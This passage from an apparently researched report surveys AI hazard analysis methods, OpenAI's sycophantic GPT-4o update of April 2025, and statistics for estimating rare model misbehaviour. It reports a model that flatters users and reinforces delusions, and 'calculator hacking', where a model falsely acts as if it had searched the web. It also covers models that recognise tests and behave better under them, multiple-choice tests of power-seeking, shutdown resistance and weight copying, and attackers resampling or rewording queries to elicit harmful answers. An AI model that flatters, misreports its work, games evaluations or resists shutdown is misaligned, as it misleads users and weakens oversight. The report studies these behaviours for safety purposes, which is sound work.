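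Both analyses also left out the well-known objection, shared by many artists, that companies train these models on their work. Rismani and colleagues mention it in the background to their study, but their data stage starts with data sets that somebody has already collected, so the analyses don't cover how the pictures were obtained. None of the six losses covers artists' income either. The analysts could have included the sourcing of pictures and artists' income under either method, but weren't required to.

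### The process-oriented version

In the 2024 paper, Rismani and colleagues drew on their experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which adapts STPA for people with no training in system safety. Besides the image generator, they applied STPA to a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies and to a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses.

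PHASE keeps the four steps and changes what analysts look for in each. They count physical harm, poor performance and social harms such as lost privacy as losses. They draw boundaries around how a system is built and used, because developers have much more control over that than over what a model learns. The guideline suggests about four to six losses and, for a first diagram, three or four controllers and controlled processes.

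The same component may appear in different positions in the control diagram. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, it only gives them feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect controls the doctors, and a false alarm becomes an unsafe control action. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the difference.

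The sepsis case also produced a hazard specific to learning from data. Hospital records contain signs of what doctors already suspected. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, and a model trained on those records could learn that a blood culture predicts sepsis. It would do well in tests on old records, but it would raise the alarm only after the doctor suspected sepsis, too late to serve as an early warning.

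The guideline divides unsafe control actions into malfunctions, bad design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination. It adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system does while the safeguards stay the same. Waymo's school bus fault fits this description well, as do the hazards that appeared when OpenAI's coding models got permission to run commands.

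The guideline doesn't remove the difficulty with general-purpose systems. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed the analysis to one filmmaker making one storyboard. That made the hazards manageable, much as an operational design domain does for a car, but someone would have to repeat the analysis for advertisers, teachers and malicious users.

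STPA is also laborious. According to the guideline, each unsafe control action should yield two to five loss scenarios. The data stage had 22 unsafe control actions, from only four control actions, so it would yield 44 to 110 scenarios. STPA doesn't include likelihoods, so a team with 110 scenarios and two weeks before launch needs another way to decide where to start.

Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that treating every relationship as control and feedback leaves little room for coworkers who make decisions together or influence one another informally. Analysts may leave out the social parts of a system even though the method allows for them. None of the three cases involved an AI agent, although the researchers think the diagrams would help show where people lack control over one.

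There is little evidence from users. Four people tested an early draft, and the researchers also taught the guideline to graduate students and presented it at workshops. The researchers say the feedback helped them validate and improve it, but they don't report which hazards these users found, how long the work took or whether two people analysing the same system produced similar lists.

### Searching by aspect

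In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) begin with the model rather than a particular product. They argue that a modern neural network has no separable parts whose failure rates an assessor could combine, and that it may reach a goal in ways its designers didn't anticipate. They compare assessing such a network to assessing a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation."

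An alternative is aspect-oriented hazard analysis. The assessor goes through a taxonomy of a system's aspects, including its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, along with the areas of life where harm might occur, called impact domains. The assessor then traces paths from these aspects to harms in society. A workbook combines the resulting estimates into a report card and records the assumptions behind them.

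In one hypothetical path, an image generator can make realistic street scenes (a capability) and has learned from its training data what a certain bank's branches look like (domain knowledge). Customers can order thousands of pictures an hour through an automated service (an affordance). The impact domain is finance. Somebody floods social media with generated pictures of queues outside the bank, worried customers withdraw their money, real queues form and the bank needs a rescue. An assessor could also find this path by working backwards, asking what might start a bank run and whether the generator could help cause it.

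An analyst who drew the boundary around the filmmaker would probably never think of the bank. The closest hazard in that analysis is that a video spreads false and harmful information, which covers the bank run only because it is so broad.

Wisakanto and colleagues want estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities would need records that don't exist. Unlike FMEA's ratings, these bands refer to real frequencies and amounts, so it makes sense to multiply them. Suppose the assessors give each step of the bank example a band that spans a factor of ten:

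| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year with this generator | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that the pictures get past the filters | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that such an attempt then causes a bank run | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Bank runs per year | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The estimated frequency of a bank run is between once in 10,000 years and once in ten years. If a bank run costs between $100 million and $1 billion, the expected loss is between $10,000 and $100 million a year. At the low end a company could reasonably do nothing, but at the high end it should probably change the product.

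The two ends would be reached only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. But assessors who underestimate the risk at one step often underestimate it at the next, so the errors may not be independent. Still, the breakdown shows where more work would help. The developer could narrow the second band in an afternoon by requesting a few hundred such pictures and counting how many the filters stop. The third would be much harder to narrow, since it depends on depositors rather than on the model.

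### Would experts have found these hazards anyway?

Rismani and colleagues called a hazard new if they knew of no discussion of it in the literature. This is a weak test of what experts would miss because, as the researchers point out, companies keep their internal processes confidential and don't publish such problems. For example, late requirements may be new to the literature, but a product manager would probably mention them quickly.

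The study also had no comparison group. Somebody who spent 60 hours thinking about an image generator without any method would surely find many hazards. The artists may also have supplied some of the hazards in the study. In the workshops, the researchers presented a list of known types of harm, asked when the tools had failed and who might get hurt, and used the answers as input for both FMEA and STPA. The researchers say that they followed the FMEA procedure strictly and didn't take failure modes from the literature, but this doesn't show how much the method contributed and how much came from fifteen well-informed artists.

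For the 2024 paper, the lead author compared the hazards with published research and consulted specialists. These checks can catch a hazard that makes no sense, but they are less likely to catch one that everybody has overlooked. The fertiliser plant comparison that Leveson described is stronger evidence for STPA, because a real fire had revealed what the HAZOP team missed. But both teams used a method, so the comparison can't show how experts without one would have done.

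Wisakanto and colleagues argue that their systematic taxonomy should lead assessors to risks they would miss if they tested only the commonly cited ones. This is plausible, and the bank example suggests how it could work. But a prompt such as "finance" helps only an assessor who knows something about bank runs, and that assessor might have thought of that risk anyway.

A fair test would give several teams the same documents and the same number of hours, but only some teams would use a method. Judges who didn't know which team had produced which list would then compare the lists with incidents that happened later. Such a test would be slow, but even two lists made independently can give a rough estimate of how many hazards were missed. Suppose two teams each find 20 hazards, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it finds about half of all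 hazards, there are about 40 in total, of which the teams have found 30 and missed 10. The true total is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to think of is usually hard for the other too.

This calculation doesn't work for the image generator's FMEA and STPA lists, because the same person led both analyses. The 2024 guideline recommends that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, work on the same system and compare their results. If they first draw up their lists separately, they can use the overlap to make an estimate with very little extra work.

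## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a harm outside the tests

Rismani and colleagues could spend 60 hours or more looking for hazards in an image generator. A company that keeps updating a chatbot has less time for each version and relies mostly on a standard set of tests. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT, in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year. The update of 25 April 2025 did well in the tests, but it made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

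### How the update got through

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed a few days later and is much more detailed.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which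 had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. The two answers tie when the thumbs signal has a third of the weight, so a fairly modest change in the weights could reverse what the model learns.

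Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality, which generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of users then tried the new version and seemed to like it.

That trial was a weaker check than it looks because it shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, and it judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The reactor's alarm had a similar problem when the same network controlled the valve. A larger trial would only have shown more precisely that people liked the update. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a later Stanford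 study in which more than 1,000 volunteers talked to a range of chatbots and gave higher ratings to responses that endorsed their behaviour.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spend a lot of time with each new model before launch, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. OpenAI had to weigh good scores and happy users against the testers' vague unease, and it launched the update.

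The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the sycophantic version for up to five days.

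### A missing row rather than a wrong number

OpenAI never estimated the risk of excessive agreement in this update. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the launch assessment listed no scenario in which the model encourages someone's delusion or impulsive decision. The testers' comment that the model seemed "slightly off" couldn't fill that gap, because it described neither an event nor a harm.

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. People at the company knew about the hazard, but its launch process didn't include it. OpenAI therefore had no estimate of this risk to evaluate, which weakens the case for blaming risk evaluation, even though the company overrode its testers and says that launching was the wrong call.

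### Counting users in distress

Once OpenAI had defined the problems, it could count them. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, the company estimated how often signs of distress appeared in a given week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
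| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and then used a detection system to flag conversations in ChatGPT's real traffic. The 0.07% for psychosis or mania comes to 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI described such conversations as extremely rare, but critics objected that this still means hundreds of thousands of people, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025).

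The 560,000 figure is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose that 0.03% of users, or 240,000 people, have the symptoms, and the system catches 90% of them, or 216,000. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,300 of everyone else, that adds about 348,000 people. The reported share would be 0.07%, but most of the people counted wouldn't have the symptoms. OpenAI didn't publish the system's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how close this example is to reality. The system will also miss some people, so the true figure could be higher than 560,000.

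Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much of this distress ChatGPT causes. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are unwell. Measuring ChatGPT's contribution would require comparing its users with similar people who don't use it, or at least tracking how users fare over time. The figures also don't measure the damage from the April update, since ChatGPT's default model by October was GPT-5.

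OpenAI also estimated that a GPT-5 update released on 3 October had cut undesirable responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. It didn't say how common those responses had been in ordinary traffic, so outsiders can't convert the percentage into a number of responses. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller drop, of 39% to 52%. They agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI warned that later measurements may not be comparable with these, which would make it hard to track improvement.

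### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

There is a strong case that the harm could have been foreseen. A company that rewards a model for pleasing people should expect some flattery. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs what OpenAI had made public before the update. In August 2024, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o included a section on emotional reliance, where the company noted that some users' language suggested they were forming a bond with the model. In March 2025, it released results from a four-week randomised trial on how chatbot design affects people's emotional responses. A commentator wrote in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while, and that the update made the problem much worse.

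OpenAI said, however, that people had used ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice a year earlier, so this use hadn't been a primary focus. Each change in the update had also looked harmless on its own, and the sycophancy probably came from combining them. A developer can know that chatbots are sometimes sycophantic without knowing which update will make them so. Waymo's school bus fault arose in much the same way.

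The first argument is stronger, because OpenAI didn't have to predict the fault to test for it. The change was large enough to become obvious within a weekend, so comparing how often the two versions agreed with the same few hundred bad plans and paranoid suspicions would probably have revealed it before launch.

### Finding hazards after release

Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody predicted. Dai and colleagues studied 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a neural network to find recurring themes without a predefined list, then tracked how common each theme was. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May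 2024, although the researchers don't formally claim that the release was the cause.

To find out whether somebody could have spotted these trends at the time, the researchers went through the posts in date order and repeatedly tested whether therapy posts had become at least 5% more common than before. If an ordinary statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, running it a hundred times independently gives a 99% chance of at least one. The researchers therefore used a test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 10% however long the monitoring lasts. It gave its first alert for 29 October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update.

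*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites this study as evidence that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists broke the news. This slightly overstates the study's findings, because the October alert was for therapy posts, not attachment, and some newspapers were already writing about chatbot therapy in late 2024, including The Washington Post four days before the alert. Still, the forum did give an early sign of where trouble might arise, since the earliest report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT that Dai and colleagues know of appeared in Rolling Stone in May 2025.

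A developer who saw that sign would still have had to read the posts and think about what could go wrong. A rise in therapy posts isn't a hazard in itself, since many of the people who wrote them said that ChatGPT had helped. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, but few people would have taken those as a warning. The researchers also already knew the outcome when they chose therapy as a theme to watch. When they used only themes learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, they got no alert.

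Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched much more widely. They argue that advance assessments often miss harms that arise in particular settings, over long periods or through unpredictable interactions between people. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from AI from 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They then had it build a list of harms from the selected posts alone, which produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The list covered the risks experts had already named and divided some of them more finely, particularly privacy violations. The researchers also saw growing concern about AI agents that breach privacy or security, employers who adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

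When the researchers read 50 posts that the filter had accepted, only 35 were about harm from AI. The later sorting into categories was supposed to remove the rest. The researchers' published accuracy figures also imply that one of the 50 rejected posts they read was about such harm. The filter rejected about five million posts, so at that rate it would have missed around 100,000. These misses matter less for identifying harms than for counting them, because a new harm needs to appear only a few times for someone to notice it.

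A bigger limitation is that the people who post are not representative. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A man who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a secret truth to him may not post at all, or may post about it enthusiastically. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) reports that forum users do describe problems that standard safety tests omit, including emotional reliance that grows gradually. But by the time they post about these problems, they or someone else may already have been harmed.

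### New tests and a broader search

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let volunteers try some versions early. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good and testers' impressions are the only evidence of a problem. This last change may be the most useful of the three, because it lets OpenAI stop a launch before anyone has identified the exact hazard.

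In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of acceptable responses before and after that month's update:

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harm intent (existing test) | 87% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 51% | 98% |
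| Delusions, psychosis or mania (new) | 27% | 93% |

The August model did much worse on the two subjects that OpenAI hadn't been testing, partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The scores are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversations, but they suggest that the company could improve quickly on a problem once it had a test for it. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, so far for self-harm and harm to others. According to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times that the company still wasn't doing enough.

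All of these tests are for known hazards. The Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore calls for "rapid, exploratory, and high-coverage risk identification" before release, so that developers don't launch models with risks they are unaware of. Casper and Mindermann cite the GPT-4o update as a case where tests missed a serious problem. Like Zanotti and colleagues, they recommend starting with small trials, as with new medicines.

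In exploratory testing of a chatbot, several hundred varied testers, or other models playing users, might talk to the old and new versions for days, and reviewers would describe any differences. Nobody would have to decide in advance to look for sycophancy. But the reviewers would still have to recognise which differences were bad, and some might well see a warmer, more encouraging chatbot as an improvement. The model might also be capable of worse behaviour than any they found. Some recent models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a clean result less reassuring.

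Testing can even be a source of harm itself: in the summer of 2026, models under evaluation acted on real outside systems.

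## Estimating how often a language model misbehaves

The tests that OpenAI added after the GPT-4o update show how a model handles difficult conversations, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. The obvious way to estimate the frequency of a known behaviour is to send the model some queries and count how often the behaviour appears.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 99.9% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If users send the model 100 million queries a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers daily. By the zero-event bound, 1,000 tests with no dangerous answers rule out only rates above about 0.3%, or 300,000 dangerous answers a day.

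### Testing on the queries users will send

Counting also requires test queries that resemble the real ones. Software engineers use an operational profile for this. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines it as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". The profile lists what users do with a system and how often. In a telephone system example, Musa (1999) gives faxes a probability of 0.15, so testers send faxes in 15% of their tests. If the system fails on one fax in 1,000 and never on anything else, its true failure rate is 0.015%. Testing only faxes would give a rate of 0.1%, nearly seven times too high, and testing no faxes would give zero.

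Nobody could list everything people do with a chatbot, but its developer has records of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these records to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers repeat the measurement on real traffic and compare the results with their estimates.

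They tried this on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only some of these behaviours. On those, they predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method.

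For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

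### The limits of proof by testing

Replaying a million conversations can give a reasonable estimate of the rate of a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. Safety engineers often need to show that failures are much rarer than that. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long the testing would take for software such as flight controls. If the software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it will run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

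The two NASA researchers also considered a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the engineers couldn't confirm this because finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

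Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. Language models are similar, because a developer can send thousands of queries at once. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million queries without a failure, which a large company can afford. Judging the answers is harder. If the grading model wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers, people will have to review about 300 false alarms. If it misses real failures, a test with no recorded failures is weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. To show that the rate is below one in a billion with the same confidence, the developer would need about three billion queries without a failure.

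### Forecasting the riskiest query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in testing. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model misbehaves each time it receives that query. An ordinary test shows only whether the model misbehaved. If a tester tries two requests for a poison recipe once each, the model may refuse both, even though one has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other a one-in-a-trillion chance.

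The method starts with a sample of queries and the elicitation probability p of each. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger sample will probably contain riskier queries. To predict how much riskier, the researchers used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. The researchers assumed that theirs would approach the Gumbel distribution, which is one of the three.

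They converted each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. If the tail has the Gumbel shape, then for large n

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b,

where a and b are constants. This is a straight line, so the researchers fitted it to the ten highest scores in the sample and extended it to larger values of n. They then turned the forecast score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

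Some invented numbers show what this means:

| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |

The two measured values are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. The formula implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. If so, someone who found the riskiest of the 100,000 queries and sent it 100 times would have about an 80% chance of getting a dangerous answer.

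The same curve helps estimate the chance that users get at least one dangerous answer when they send n queries once each. That chance is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), and it can be high even if no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. For safety, forecasts that are too high are usually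 preferable to ones that are too low. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is still a lot for a company deciding whether to release a model. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, although a model could phrase the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Counting such answers comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, but a harmless answer could also contain the keyword.

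The researchers also tested for misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down, or copy its own weights or other important information elsewhere. They varied the system prompt 100,000 times, for example by making the model a sales or medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. When no prompt in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. It is unclear whether a model that picks the power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question would seek power in a real task.

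The simulated deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the sample, so the researchers could check the forecasts. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that is only a little further along a logarithmic scale. They may be right, but a developer couldn't check such a forecast before release, and it would extrapolate from a line fitted to just ten points.

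### Cheaper ways to measure rare answers

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities directly takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of one. On small models whose weights anyone can download, this method gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

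Their results also show how misleading a single test can be. They asked five models 313 harmful questions without trying to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, with the answer's most likely wording, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When they asked it each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

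Angell and colleagues then used extreme-value theory to forecast the riskiest queries in a set of 7,725 paraphrases. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers used 30% of the set to predict the other 70%, so they extrapolated by a factor of only about 2.3. They also split the set at random, which probably put paraphrases of the same question in both parts. This made their test much easier than the one Jones and colleagues ran.

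Other researchers have worked on even rarer events in tiny models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often random inputs make a model produce a particular word or word fragment, with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Some existing methods often returned zero because they never found an input that produced the target, while another tended to overestimate. Their new method usually did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The method that overestimated could do better when they penalised underestimates more heavily, so it may suit people trying to rule out a catastrophe. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied a model that writes children's stories and described the field as "still in its infancy".

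### Reliable agents and accurate agents

An AI agent, which acts through tools instead of only answering questions, can also fail in ways that an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 80% and fails at the rest, so its owner can give those to a person. The second has an 80% chance of succeeding at every task, so its owner can't predict which attempts will fail.

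Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times. If p is the share of successful runs, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over its tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. The researchers also measure robustness (whether performance holds up when they reword instructions or make tools fail), predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does).

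Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had already completed. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better, but this didn't always help users tell which attempts had failed.

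The customer-service agents most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount. Newer models did this less, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their experiment was also too small to measure how often such disasters happen. Even if an agent had completed all 130 customer-service runs without a serious violation, its true rate could still be as high as about 2%. A company can use the consistency and robustness figures to decide how closely to supervise an agent, but not to estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe.

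### When use or the model changes

All these estimates assume that future use will resemble the test. Chatbot use changes with the seasons, the news and the tools that a company connects to the model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations, which would help with gradual changes but can't show what a model will do with a tool added later.

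An update can also make earlier results poor evidence, as it did with Waymo's school bus fault. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues concluded that replaying old conversations through the new model would have revealed it before release, but they reached that conclusion after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### When the model recognises the test

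Unlike a valve or a seal, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

An estimate can be far too low if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but recognises 95% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the true one. Running more tests will only make them more confident in the wrong number.

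Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own past conversations into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones. A model can recognise a test when asked without having thought about being tested while answering. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it was in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations from alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

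An estimate can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If the task itself looks like a test, the model will be just as suspicious when a real user sets it, so the result may still be a fair guide. Suspicion caused by an unrealistic fake company network is a bigger problem, because a real network won't contain the same clues.

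Realistic tests are harder to create for agents, because a developer can't give an unreleased model free access to live systems just to test it. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate tool responses in coding tasks, then had a judge model try to tell the imitated sessions from the real ones. When the imitating model had only basic information, it fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. When it also had the original session, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice subtler differences and recognize the test.

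### Attackers and the worst case

An operational profile gives each kind of query a frequency, but attackers choose their queries according to what works. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. An attacker can also try new wordings, and may find one that is thousands of times more effective. Jones and colleagues assumed that users wouldn't adapt their queries like this, and that test queries and later queries would come from the same distribution.

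For this reason, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. The paraphrase that gave Phi-4 a 19% chance of answering harmfully shows that the model's highest elicitation probability is at least about 19%, but another query might have a 90% chance of eliciting a harmful answer. Similarly, the most harmful answer in a sample may not be the most harmful one the model could give. An extreme-value forecast isn't an upper bound either, because it estimates the worst result among a given number of similar queries, and an attacker may send a different kind.

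Ordinary users can also trigger failures that testing missed. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer who simulates one million has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate to account for this, much as Angell and colleagues do with altered models. The developer would need some idea of which conversations those are.

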